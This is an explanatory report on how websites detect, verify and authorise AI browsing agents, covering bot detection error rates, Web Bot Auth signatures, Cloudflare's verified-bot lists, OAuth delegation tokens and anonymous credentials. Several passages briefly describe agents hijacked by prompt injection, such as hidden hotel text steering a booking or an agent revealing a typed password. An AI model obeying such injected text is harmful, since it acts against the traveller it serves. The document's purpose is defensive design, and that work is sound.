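In all four studies, the researchers knew in advance which agents would visit. Real sites will also get agents they haven't seen before, and agents change quickly. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months.

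People also lose some privacy when a site detects agents by their behaviour, because the site has to record how every customer types and moves the mouse. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute through their browsing behaviour.

### Agents in the user's own browser

A local agent weakens nearly all of these signals because it uses the traveller's own browser name, network address and fingerprint. The browser may also hold cookies from last year's booking. If the agent can't solve a CAPTCHA, the traveller can solve it.

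The test results fit this. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, the two agents that passed every defence, are both local. In Wang and colleagues' trial, Cloudflare's controls blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the agents running on the researchers' own computers still completed their tasks.

The remaining signal is behaviour, but even this becomes ambiguous when a person and an agent share a visit. The traveller might search by hand, let the agent fill in the guests' names, and then check the dates and pay. There may be no correct way to label such a visit as human or agent. The four studies compared visits by agents with visits by people, so they don't show how well a detector would handle a shared visit.

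Some people also behave a little like agents. Someone using a password manager fills in a field in one step, and a blind customer using a screen reader may never move the mouse. A sample of fifty-six students is unlikely to include many screen reader users, so the published error rates for people could be lower than the true rates for these customers, whom a false alarm would hurt most.

### What a flag is worth

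Suppose the booking site gets 100,000 visits, 10% of them by agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people. These numbers are invented. The detector's accuracy is worse than the best laboratory results but much better than that of Cloudflare's free controls.

| | Visits | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People | 90,000 | 1,800 | 88,200 |
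| Total | 100,000 | 10,800 | 89,200 |

The detector wrongly flags only one person in fifty, but one flag in six is wrong because there are nine times as many people as agents. On a site where agents make only 1% of the visits, the same detector would flag 900 agents and 1,980 people in 100,000 visits, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong. To work out how many customers it will wrongly flag, a site therefore needs to know its own share of agents as well as the vendor's error rates, and that share is hard to measure without a detector.

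A correct flag still doesn't show that the agent is harmful. Suppose 100 of the agents (1%) are hoarding rooms or testing stolen cards. If the detector catches these as often as the others, they will make up 90 of the 9,000 agents it flags, which is still 1%. Blocking every flagged visit would stop those 90 but would also turn away 8,910 harmless agents and 1,800 people, or 119 harmless visitors for each harmful one. The real ratio would probably be worse, because card thieves have more reason than travellers to hide their agents. Most thieves who type by hand would also get through.

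Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, similarly writes that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". It would prefer that sites ask whether a visit is part of an attack, or whether a crawler brings enough traffic to justify the load it puts on the site. It also supports anonymous credentials, which would let visitors prove good conduct without revealing who they are.

A flag is more useful when the site responds to it mildly. If the flagged visitor is a person, confirming the dates takes them a few seconds, whereas blocking them can lose the site a booking.

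### Blocking by accident

Walmart said that it had not designed its checks to stop Muse, and this is plausible. PPC Land reports that Muse runs on its own virtual machine and opens its own browser, so it probably shares several features with the scrapers that a large shop tries to keep out. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) lists mistaking agents for scrapers as one reason sites block them. It is not publicly known which of Walmart's checks stopped Muse.

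Amazon's block, by contrast, was deliberate. Amazon first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). To a user, the two blocks could look much the same, because in both cases the agent fails to buy the product. Walmart and Meta have since worked more closely together, and by December Walmart was deciding which products Muse could choose from (Manic, 2026, *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*).

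Smaller sites may block agents without choosing to. Cloudflare announced in its documentation that from 15 September 2026, new websites on its network would by default block bots it classifies as agents from pages that display advertisements. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* counts Gemini or Claude operating Chrome as agents, and notes that a person is often waiting for the result. The default makes sense for a newspaper that depends on advertising, but a small hotel that shows a few advertisements next to its room list could lose bookings without knowing why.

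The hotel can easily check for this by asking a few popular agents to book a room and seeing where they get stuck. It should repeat the test from time to time, since both the agents and the defences change.

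## How can an agent prove which operator runs it?

A hotel that wants to take bookings from ChatGPT's agent needs to tell it apart from impostors. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing requests, is meant to make this possible.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version and explains why older methods are not enough. Browser names can be faked, and lists of network addresses are hard to interpret because many operators rent their addresses from a cloud company that has other customers. Buying their own block of addresses is expensive. An operator could agree on a password with each website, but that is practical only for a few partners.

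### How signing works

1. The operator generates a secret key for signing requests and a matching public key for checking the signatures.
2. The operator puts the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed place on its own website.
3. Each time the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs certain parts of the request. It adds the signature and a line called Signature-Agent, which gives the address of the operator's website.
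4. The booking site fetches the key directory from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The site uses the public key to check that the signature matches the request it received, and it checks that the signature hasn't expired.

Here is a simplified request from an invented operator, agent.example, whose agent is looking for a room in Lisbon:

```
GET /rooms?city=lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: hotels.example
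User-Agent: Chrome
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796464860;
    keyid="Kx7fQ2"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:pQ9vT4mZ:
```

| Part of the request | What it does |
|---|---|
| GET | Asks for the page of rooms in Lisbon |
| Host | Names the site that should receive the request |
| User-Agent | Gives the browser's name, so that the site sends a page that works in Chrome |
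| Signature-Agent | Gives the address where the operator publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input | Lists the signed parts, which here are the booking site's name ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent line |
| created, expires | Make the signature valid for one minute from 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, counted in seconds since 1970 |
| keyid | Shows which of the operator's keys to use, by a fingerprint computed from the key |
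| tag | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | Contains the code that the operator computed with its secret key |

Real fingerprints and signatures are much longer.

The address in the Signature-Agent line is only a claim until the site has found a matching key there. The site must also record which address each key came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key on their own website and visit the booking site once so that it stores the key. They could then sign a request with that key but give OpenAI's address. If the booking site looked up keys only by fingerprint, it would find the attacker's key, confirm the signature and wrongly accept the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because nobody would have fetched its directory.

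Sometimes the check can't be completed, for example because the operator's website is down. Meunier and Major recommend recording such a request as "unverified" rather than "invalid" and leaving it to the site's usual bot checks. They give similar advice about unsigned requests. Most requests on the web have no signature, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is an agent or a person, or that they are hiding something.

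Checking signatures takes some computation, and fetching a new operator's keys delays its first request. Cloudflare expected, when it proposed the system in 2025, that the extra work would be noticeable across the whole internet but worthwhile, given what sites already spend on fighting bots. Fetching keys also creates a security risk, because the site's server has to fetch a file from an address that a stranger has chosen. The server needs to limit the file's size and the waiting time, and it should refuse addresses inside the site's own network.

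### What a valid signature proves

Signatures stop simple impersonation. A scraper can call itself ChatGPT or copy a browser name, but it can't produce OpenAI's signature.

The site still has to decide what to do with an unsigned request that uses a well-known agent's name. If the operator signs all of its agent's requests, the site can safely treat the unsigned one as fake. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so the site also has to check the network address of unsigned requests that use that agent's name.

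The signature also doesn't show that the operator is the company its address suggests. Anyone can register a domain that looks like OpenAI's, publish a key there and sign requests correctly. The booking site therefore has to learn OpenAI's actual address from OpenAI or from a list it trusts.

Anyone who steals the key can pass the check by signing new requests as the operator. The draft has no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator can remove it from the directory, but each site will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's sample directory.

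An attacker who can't get the key may still be able to copy a signed request and send it again (a replay). Encryption hides requests on their way to the site, so the attacker would probably need access to server logs or to a company that handles the site's traffic. What a replay can achieve depends on what the operator signed. The signature in the example covers the name of the booking site but not the page, so until it expires, an attacker could attach it to any request to that site, including a booking, but not to requests to other sites. To make a booking in the traveller's account, the attacker would also need the traveller's login cookie.

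An operator can limit replays by signing more of the request, such as the page address and the contents of the booking form, and by making signatures expire sooner. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. Cloudflare's guide for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, says a minute is often enough.

Neither measure stops an attacker from sending an exact copy of a booking within that minute. To prevent this, the operator can add a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the site can refuse any nonce it has seen before. Few sites seem to check nonces. Cloudflare recommends that operators include one but doesn't check it, and *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) reports finding no verifier that did. The booking site should therefore have its own check for duplicate bookings, which would also catch an agent that clicks "book" twice.

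Signatures don't stop bad behaviour. Even an agent hijacked by a prompt injection sends correctly signed requests. The site will know which operator to complain to, and it can slow down or block all requests from that operator's address. But blocking only works on operators that want to keep their address. OpenAI would lose a lot by abandoning its address, but a card thief can set up a new one in minutes. Meunier and Major accept this limit because they designed the system for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

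### An unfinished standard

The IETF's working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is still a work in progress, and this version expires on 5 March 2027. The group is well behind schedule, because its charter on IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page set an April 2026 date for submitting a finished specification for approval. According to the slides in IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, the group found at its first meeting that it had no clear view of what the work should cover and went back to writing down its requirements.

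OpenAI and Google already sign requests, and card networks have built payment protocols on the same signatures, although the standard isn't finished. The early versions don't all work together. In late August, Cloudflare still accepted only an older form of the Signature-Agent line, which has the address but not the label "sig=" in front of it. The current draft requires the label, so Cloudflare would have rejected the request to the booking site above. Until the mismatch is fixed, Singh advises operators to send the older form, which more sites can read, and sites to accept both.

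### Cloudflare's list

A small hotel is unlikely to research the address behind every signed request. It can leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, which checks signatures for the websites on its network and keeps a list of the bots it recognises.

Cloudflare launched a "signed agents" category in August 2025. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, it was for agents that take direction from end users, follow Cloudflare's policy, and have their requests signed by the operator or a remote browser company. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), and Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent out remote browsers for agents. The category also included Cloudflare's own remote browser service.

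In July 2026, Cloudflare merged these agents into its main list of verified bots. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a bot must identify itself honestly and avoid abusive behaviour to get on the list. It can identify itself with Web Bot Auth or with older methods, such as a published list of network addresses together with a stable name. Good behaviour includes obeying robots.txt, which agents such as Google's generally ignore. If an organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, Cloudflare may remove all of its bots.

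Sites used to allow bots on the list by default. Now being listed only makes a bot eligible, and each site's settings for that type of bot determine whether it gets in. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default, so operators have a reason to join. But joining doesn't guarantee access and could backfire, as it apparently did for Manus in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Who answers for the key?

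OpenAI both runs ChatGPT agent and signs its requests. But a developer may build and run an agent that uses Browserbase's remote browser. If Browserbase signs that agent's requests, the booking site can identify Browserbase but not the developer. Cloudflare labels both kinds of service "intermediary" and warns sites that they may trust the company without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra line in the request that names the party behind the intermediary.

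Meunier and Major allow a request to carry two signatures, one from the agent and one from the remote browser, which the site can check separately. But the browser's signature shows only that the browser company passed on a request containing the agent's signature, not that the agent's operator had authorised the company to do so.

Small operators, such as a developer who runs an agent on a laptop, may not have a website on which to publish a key. Singh proposes that other organisations host key directories for many operators, while each operator keeps its own secret key. Singh runs software for such a service and so has a stake in the idea. The IETF group hasn't adopted the proposal.

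| | Operator publishes its own keys | Platform signs for its customers | Host publishes keys for many operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret key | Operator | Platform | Operator |
| Whom the site can hold responsible | Operator | Platform | Host, and the operator through it |
| Can the operator change platforms and keep its identity? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Work for the operator | High | None | Low |

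The entry for responsibility in the last column is the difficult one. Suppose a host publishes keys for 500 operators at one address, and one of them hoards rooms in Lisbon. If the booking site treats the address as a single operator, it has to block all 500 or none. Singh reports that at least one widely used verifier treats a directory this way. The simplest solution is for the host to give each operator a separate subdomain, which existing software would recognise as a separate identity. The September draft also lets an operator give the full address of its own key file, so several operators can share a website without sharing an identity.

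Separate addresses allow the site to block the right operator, but the site still doesn't know who that operator is. A host might check only that a new customer has the secret key, or it might also check the customer's domain or legal identity. If it checked only the key, the booking site could recognise the same operator on its next visit but wouldn't know where to send a bill. Singh wants hosts to publish which of these checks they make. Singh also wants sites to keep copies of hosted directories for minutes rather than a day, since a host with hundreds of customers will need to remove keys often.

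An operator can describe itself in a "Signature Agent Card", a file that lists its identity, its keys, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The format comes from another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026). Anyone could maintain a registry of such cards. A card would help the booking site notice that a supposed price-comparison agent had started reserving rooms. However, the operator writes the card, so the site can't rely on it as evidence of who the operator is or how its agent behaves.

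### Who gets to be on the list?

Many engineers doubt that sites should identify bots at all. At the working group's meeting in November 2025, Daniel Gillmor argued that if sites and scrapers kept trying to outwit each other anyway, the main effect of Web Bot Auth would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers", according to the IETF's minutes (2025). Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, using a bot to see the prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it. Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to manage and was more worried about independent ones with few resources.

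Curated lists add to this problem because a few companies decide who is on them. More than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare, which describes the loss of its trust as "a deterrent with teeth". If Cloudflare wrongly refuses to list an agent, that agent could lose access to thousands of sites whose owners never considered it. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a post by Agent Community, calls the signatures "the right primitive" but says their current form serves Cloudflare's "moat" against competitors.

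Applying to Cloudflare has also been frustrating. Laxman admits in *BotBase for Operators* that operators told the company it was like submitting to "a black box". Since August 2026, they have been able to see their application's status and the reasons for a rejection. Cloudflare has automated many of the checks because yearly applications have grown about sevenfold since 2023. Laxman says hundreds of bots are listed but doesn't give a rejection rate, so it is hard to tell how many legitimate operators Cloudflare turns away. Singh expects hundreds of thousands of independent operators and doesn't think hand-picked lists can keep up.

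Local agents fit the system worst. If the maker of an open-source agent included one secret key in the software, everyone who downloaded it could sign as that agent. Giving each user a separate key would avoid this, but sites could then track people by their keys, which Meunier and Major warn against. The maker could instead keep the key on its own server and sign each request there. It could then see which sites each user visits, though a company like Perplexity, whose servers already receive screenshots of the pages, would learn little new. A person who runs an agent with no company behind it has no such server.

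Supporters of Web Bot Auth reply that it doesn't require a list. Meunier told the November meeting that one aim was to get bots fair access to the internet. An operator can publish a key without permission, and any site can check the operator's signatures without having dealt with it before. Under its charter, the IETF group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and rating bots is outside its scope.

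Sites can already verify agents' requests themselves. Google publishes instructions for verifying its agent's requests, and free software is available for the common web servers Apache and Caddy. ModPageSpeed's *Web Bot Auth* describes another tool, which is experimental, off by default and can only observe requests. A site on Cloudflare's network can ask Cloudflare to turn off its verification so that the site can verify requests itself.

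This answers the complaint about who can check a signature but not the one about who gets in. The booking site could verify a signature from an unknown developer in Porto and still have no reason to trust them. Most small sites will probably use someone else's list or keep the default settings, so whoever writes the list and the defaults will have a lot of power even though the protocol is open. Email may be a guide to what will happen. Any domain can sign its email, but Singh notes that most domains that sign publish their keys through a handful of mail providers.

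The booking site can rely less on such lists with fairly little work. It could use its records to find the ten or twenty operators that bring the most bookings, confirm their addresses and admit them directly. It could let other agents search, signed or not, and apply its ordinary checks when they try to book. This would be more work than using Cloudflare's defaults, but it would let the developer in Porto build a record with the site without first getting onto a list.

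Cloudflare acknowledges that its approach may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how many requests it accepts, without linking a request to a particular sender. The working group gave the idea 40 minutes on its July agenda, as much as it gave to signatures (IETF, 2026). Such a system might suit the Consumer Reports bot, which only needs to read prices. It would suit bookings less well, because a hotel left with ten unwanted rooms would not know which operator to contact.

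## How can a service know whom an agent acts for?

OpenAI's signature on a request shows the booking site that OpenAI's agent sent it, but not which of the agent's users, who may number in the thousands, it was sent for. Suppose 5,000 travellers each book a room through the agent in a month, and another person uses it to reserve forty rooms for resale. Using the invented figures from earlier, each unwanted booking costs the site €200, so the reseller costs it €8,000. Blocking the agent altogether would stop the reseller but cost the site about €40,000 in lost profit, at €8 a booking.

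Cloudflare calls this "transitive trust", since trust in an operator extends to all its users. To block only the reseller, the site has to tell the agent's users apart, but it doesn't need their names. If an agent wants to use a customer's account, the site also needs evidence that the customer agreed.

### Why not give the agent a password?

The simplest way for an agent to show whom it acts for is to log in as that person. Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers, supports this through the password manager 1Password. Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* says that agents can use "the same vaults people already trust".

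Having the agent log in as the customer is the worst solution for the service. The login looks like any other customer login, so the service can't give the agent narrower rights than the customer has or tell which of them made a wrong booking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls this impersonation and argues that delegation should replace it. The white paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard.

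Giving the agent a password is bad for the traveller too. The agent gets access to the whole account, and the traveller can't take the password back from one agent without changing it everywhere else they use it. If they typed it into the agent's instructions, a prompt injection might get the agent to reveal it.

A password vault can keep the password away from the AI model, as OpenAI's separate login form does. That deals with the last problem but not the others, because the agent still gets the traveller's full session.

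The big advantage of passwords is that they already work on nearly every site. If the booking site offers no other way for agents to get into an account, some customers will share their passwords with them even if its terms forbid it.

### How a user can delegate without a password

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to their account without giving it their password. Many people have used it to let a calendar app read their events. With an agent, it could work like this:

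1. The traveller asks the agent to connect to the booking site. The agent's operator sends the traveller's browser to a permission page on that site.
2. The traveller signs in there, so only the booking site sees the password. The page names the agent and lists what it wants to do, such as making bookings.
3. The traveller approves, and the site sends the browser back to the operator with a code that works once.
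4. The operator's server sends the code to the booking site and receives a token in exchange.
5. The agent includes the token in its requests, and the site checks what the token allows.

The traveller can later cancel the token on the booking site without changing the password or affecting any other app.

The code in step 3 passes through the traveller's browser, where malicious software could copy it. To stop a thief from using the code, the operator generates a random secret at the start and sends the site only a hash of it, a short string that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. In step 4, the operator must reveal the secret itself, which the thief doesn't have. According to South, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, requires this protection.

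The booking site has to build and maintain the permission page, and every extra step will lose some customers. But the site can leave searching open to everyone. South and colleagues note that an agent may need no authorisation to look for information. A traveller whose agent compares twelve sites would then have to approve only the site where it books.

### Three tokens

An OAuth token tells the booking site that a program may use an account. It doesn't have to say that the program is an AI agent, what that agent is capable of, or who is responsible for it. South and colleagues would add this information by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Their scheme uses three tokens:

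| Token | What it tells the booking site |
|---|---|
| User's token | Who the traveller is, according to an identity provider such as Google |
| Agent's token | Which agent this is, and its relevant properties and limitations |
| Delegation token | That this traveller has authorised this agent, for which actions and until when |

The user's token doesn't have to contain a legal name. South and colleagues would accept a token linked to an email account, which is what most apps use now, or to an account that exists only within one organisation.

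They use a medical example to explain why the agent's token is needed. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it everything the doctor can see, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can't process video. It makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard warning that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the warning. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

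The delegation token joins the other two. Here is a simplified one for the Lisbon trip, with invented names:

```
user:     traveller-7194
agent:    agent.example/booking/83
service:  hotels.example
allowed:  book one double room, 12-14 March
limit:    150 EUR per night
expires:  2026-12-06 10:00 UTC
signature: mB8rX2kQ
```

The signature covers all the other lines. If the agent changed the limit to €400, the signature would no longer match.

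### One delegated request

Suppose the agent finds a room for €140 a night and sends a booking request with these tokens. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends three checks on every request with serious consequences.

The site first checks who sent the request. It verifies the operator's signature and confirms that the agent's token lists that operator as responsible for the agent. A thief who had copied all three tokens would fail this check because they couldn't sign requests as agent.example.

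Then it checks what the traveller allowed. The delegation token must be genuine, unexpired and not cancelled by the traveller, and it must name this traveller, this agent and this site. The room must also fit the permission, and it does because it is a double for the right nights at less than €150.

Finally, the site applies its own limits, which might include asking the traveller to confirm a non-refundable booking. If all the checks pass, it books the room and sends the traveller a receipt, so they can see what the agent did and challenge it.

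These checks hold even if someone has hijacked the agent. A hotel whose hidden text persuades the agent to choose a €400 suite won't get the booking, because the site rejects any price above the token's limit. But a hotel that persuades the agent to choose a bad room at €150 will get the booking. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes a similar point about identifying agents in general, which doesn't tell a site whether to let them in.

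Loosemore's rule for the first check is "No signature, no entry". The rule is reasonable for agents that arrive with tokens, but a site can't apply it to everyone, because human customers don't sign their requests and local agents look like human customers. Loosemore accepts this. When a visitor provides no evidence, he relies on limits on the action itself, such as spending caps and confirmations.

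### What existing standards can't do yet

Delegation works best when one person connects one agent to one service and is present while the agent works. According to South's white paper, OAuth already handles this case well but handles several others less well.

| Situation | What the white paper finds | Example at the booking site |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves while the agent works | OAuth may fall short, since a task can outlast its token | The agent waits three weeks for a price to fall |
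| Several people share an agent | No popular protocol supports this | Four friends plan a trip together, and only one may spend money |
| The agent clicks through web pages | The agent bypasses permissions that are built into APIs | A local agent uses the traveller's open session and never requests a token |
| The agent passes work to another agent | There is no clear way to narrow the permission at each step | A travel assistant hands the hotel search to a specialist |

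According to the white paper, users could also face thousands of approval requests as agents spread, and people who see that many will start approving them without reading. Asking less often means giving each agent broader permission in advance, which makes a mistake or a hijacking more harmful. The booking site has to balance these risks, and one approval per trip seems about right for hotels.

Even a carefully read approval doesn't help much if the site can't identify the software that asked for it. MCP dealt with the large number of agents by letting any program register itself with a service and obtain credentials. This avoids manual registration, but South warns that it leaves services with many anonymous programs. The booking site could ask each program to sign its registration with an operator's Web Bot Auth key, but this would exclude developers who don't have one.

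### When one agent hires another

Suppose the traveller lets a general assistant spend €800 on flights and a hotel. The assistant passes the hotel booking to a specialist agent from another company. There are three ways to give the specialist the authority it needs, and each has drawbacks.

The assistant could give the specialist its own token, but the specialist could then spend the whole €800, and the booking site would have no record that a second company was involved. Alternatively, the specialist could ask the traveller for a new permission, but if it hires another agent, the traveller will soon be approving requests from companies they've never heard of.

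The better way is for the assistant to issue a narrower token, which allows the specialist to book one room in Lisbon at up to €150 a night and expires in an hour. The booking site would receive the chain of tokens and check that no link grants more than the link before it:

| Link in the chain | Maximum spending | What it allows | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to assistant | €800 in total | Flights and a hotel | 7 days |
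| Assistant to specialist | €150 a night for 2 nights | One hotel room in Lisbon | 1 hour |

A site can easily check whether one token's permissions fit within another's when the permissions are numbers. This is harder when one company's token allows "travel" and another's allows "accommodation and extras", because the site has to decide whether the second falls within the first. Cancelling permissions is also difficult. If the traveller withdraws the assistant's permission, the specialist's token should stop working immediately, but the booking site can't detect this unless it checks with whoever keeps track of the assistant's token.

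A year after the October 2025 white paper, engineers were still discussing what an OAuth identifier refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes an IETF meeting in San Francisco where two working groups discussed the question. The identifier could refer to a piece of software, such as ChatGPT agent, or to one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a subagent, since both may be copies of the same software with different permissions.

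Flanagan doubts that everyone in a transaction needs to know everything about the chain. For an ordinary booking, the site probably needs only valid authority and one company that accepts responsibility. It could ask the companies to keep records of the rest of the chain in case something goes wrong.

### Cloudflare's proposal

*Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, a position paper on hosted agents that Cloudflare published on 5 November 2026, argues that agents act for millions of people but that websites see only the intermediary. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the paper lists 14 problems, from disputed purchases to articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the advertisements, and finds that websites bear nearly all the costs. Cloudflare has an interest in saying this because it sells its services to websites,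 but an affected business, such as a hotel with an empty room, would probably agree.

The paper's main rule is that the relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation", so a site should be able to recognise a returning customer or ban an abusive one, whether they come in person or send an agent. The paper also sets out four levels of user identity. This is more useful than sorting users into known and unknown, because a site needs to know more about a guest than about someone comparing prices.

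Cloudflare thinks sites will eventually have to deal with intermediaries. A site can ask its customers to turn off a VPN if few of them use one, but it can't turn away most of its visitors. Rijo notes that Cloudflare gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date by which agents will be the majority. For now, banks and large shops evidently feel able to refuse agents.

One of the tools is already available. The Hashed User ID lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare computes it by hashing the username separately for each website. The result might look like this, with invented names and codes:

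```
ana.p at hotels.example   ->  7c1e90
ana.p at flights.example  ->  e24b57
```

If ana.p reserves forty rooms through ChatGPT, the booking site can block her code, 7c1e90, without blocking the other 5,000 travellers. Her code stays the same on every visit, so the block still works if she returns with a different agent. The airline can't use that code to find her among its own customers, because she has a different code there.

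This is a modest improvement for a site that has its own accounts. The site could already suspend ana.p, but now Cloudflare can stop her requests before they reach the site's servers. The tool doesn't help with guests who book without an account, because they have no username to hash. A determined reseller can also open forty accounts and reserve one room with each, which is known as a Sybil attack. The site would then need to ask for something harder to get than a username, such as a verified phone number or a payment card.

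Cloudflare also announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to develop open standards for how an agent proves who it is and whom it works for, and to bring them to the IETF. It didn't name the members. The membership matters a lot because only the operator of a hosted agent knows which of its users sent a request. OpenAI and Meta have some reason to share this, as it would stop one user's behaviour from getting all their users blocked. They also have reasons not to, including protecting their users' privacy and keeping the customer relationship to themselves. If the coalition consists mainly of websites and security companies, it may produce a good standard that few agents use.

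### What an identity can reveal

Identity binding ties an agent's actions to a person or company. This gives a service someone to hold responsible, but it also creates records of what people do.

Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services combine their records. People use agents to look for housing they can afford, manage an illness, find new clients without telling their current ones, or navigate websites that a disability makes hard to use. Companies already track people across the web, but an agent's instructions can reveal much more than the list of pages it visited. The pages might show that someone looked at several airlines, while the instructions could show that they need a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

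Delegation tokens could make this worse. The booking site can see from the token above that the traveller would pay €150 a night. If it sees the token before showing any prices, it could list the €149 rooms first and hide the €110 ones. The agent should withhold its token until the site has quoted a price, or send one that covers only the room it has chosen.

The other risks can be reduced too. OpenID Connect lets an identity provider give each site a different code for the same user, much as Cloudflare's hashes do, although the provider can still see where the user signs in. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for a person's work and private life, so that a service can reject an agent that brings information from one into the other.

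A service can also ask for less. Flanagan points out that an agent can prove it has authority without revealing who granted it. The booking site could match what it asks to what the agent is doing:

| What the agent does | What the site needs to know about the user |
|---|---|
| Searches for rooms | Nothing, unless the number of searches becomes a burden |
| Holds a room without paying | Whether the same user is already holding others |
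| Books through an account | Which account it is, and that the owner agreed |
| Registers the guest with the hotel | The guest's name |

Holding rooms is the difficult case, because the site needs to limit each person without necessarily knowing who they are.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare argues that access to websites can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Access is decentralised if nobody has to approve those who take part, and accountable if people who misbehave lose something.

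- **Decentralised and anonymous:** this is how most of the web works. If the booking site blocks someone who hoards rooms, they come back as a new visitor and lose nothing.
- **Decentralised and accountable:** "Sign in with" buttons are Cloudflare's example. The site can ban a user for good, but the user has to register and the sign-in company learns where they go.
- **Anonymous and accountable:** somebody has to set rules for who may vouch for visitors and enforce them. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that achieves both for the same party.

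This is a useful way to think about the choices, but it isn't a mathematical proof, and the properties come in degrees. Cloudflare itself says the open web can't give up decentralisation, but still looks for a system that is also private and accountable. It takes some hope from the certificates that prove a website's identity to browsers. Many organisations issue them, and one that breaks the rules faces consequences, but nothing similar exists for a website's visitors.

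### Proving something without giving a name

Privacy Pass is a standard for tokens that show a visitor has passed a check, such as a CAPTCHA, without identifying the visitor. Cloudflare has supported it since 2019 and now handles billions of tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' network addresses.

The trick is that the issuer signs a token without seeing it. One version uses RSA, a common type of digital signature. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The numbers are chosen so that raising a value to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the original value again, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. With toy numbers *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, it goes as follows:

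1. The traveller's browser picks a token number, 5, and a random number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks the traveller in whatever way it has promised to. It then signs by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28, and sends that back.
3. The browser divides by its random number and gets 28 ÷ 2 = 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5, although the issuer has never seen a 5.
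4. The agent shows the booking site 5 and 14. The site computes 14³, which leaves 5, so it knows the signature is genuine.

Even if the issuer and the booking site compare records, they can't connect the 7 to the 5, since a different random number would have turned another token number into the same 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token number before signing it.

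The mathematics hides only the token. The site may still recognise the traveller by their network address, cookies or the timing of the requests, as Cloudflare acknowledges. If the agent books through an account, the token gives no anonymity.

Privacy Pass also has practical limits. If a visitor receives 100 tokens and starts misbehaving after using two, they keep the other 98, because nobody can tell which ones to cancel. Each token works only once, so a busy agent needs a large supply.

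Cloudflare is helping to develop replacements. One of them, Anonymous Credit Tokens, lets a visitor prove a good history with a service without revealing which user they are. The booking site might give each visitor ten credits, take one for every room they hold, and return it when they pay or release the room in time. A hoarder would run out of credits after ten rooms, and the site wouldn't learn who they were. But this only works if the hoarder can't collect another ten credits by posing as a new visitor, so somebody still has to check whether visitors who appear to be new have been there before.

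### PACT and the choice of issuers

Companies that already know their customers could do this checking. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* that Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla were developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a protocol for verifying legitimate visitors without tracking them. In a system like this, a shop where the traveller has bought things for six years might vouch for them to the booking site, where they are a new customer.

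According to SecurityBrief, the companies hope that sites could then distinguish people and authorised agents from abusive traffic without CAPTCHAs, forced logins or tracking cookies. Shopify has joined the effort, which makes sense because its shops lose sales when a fraud check stops a real customer.

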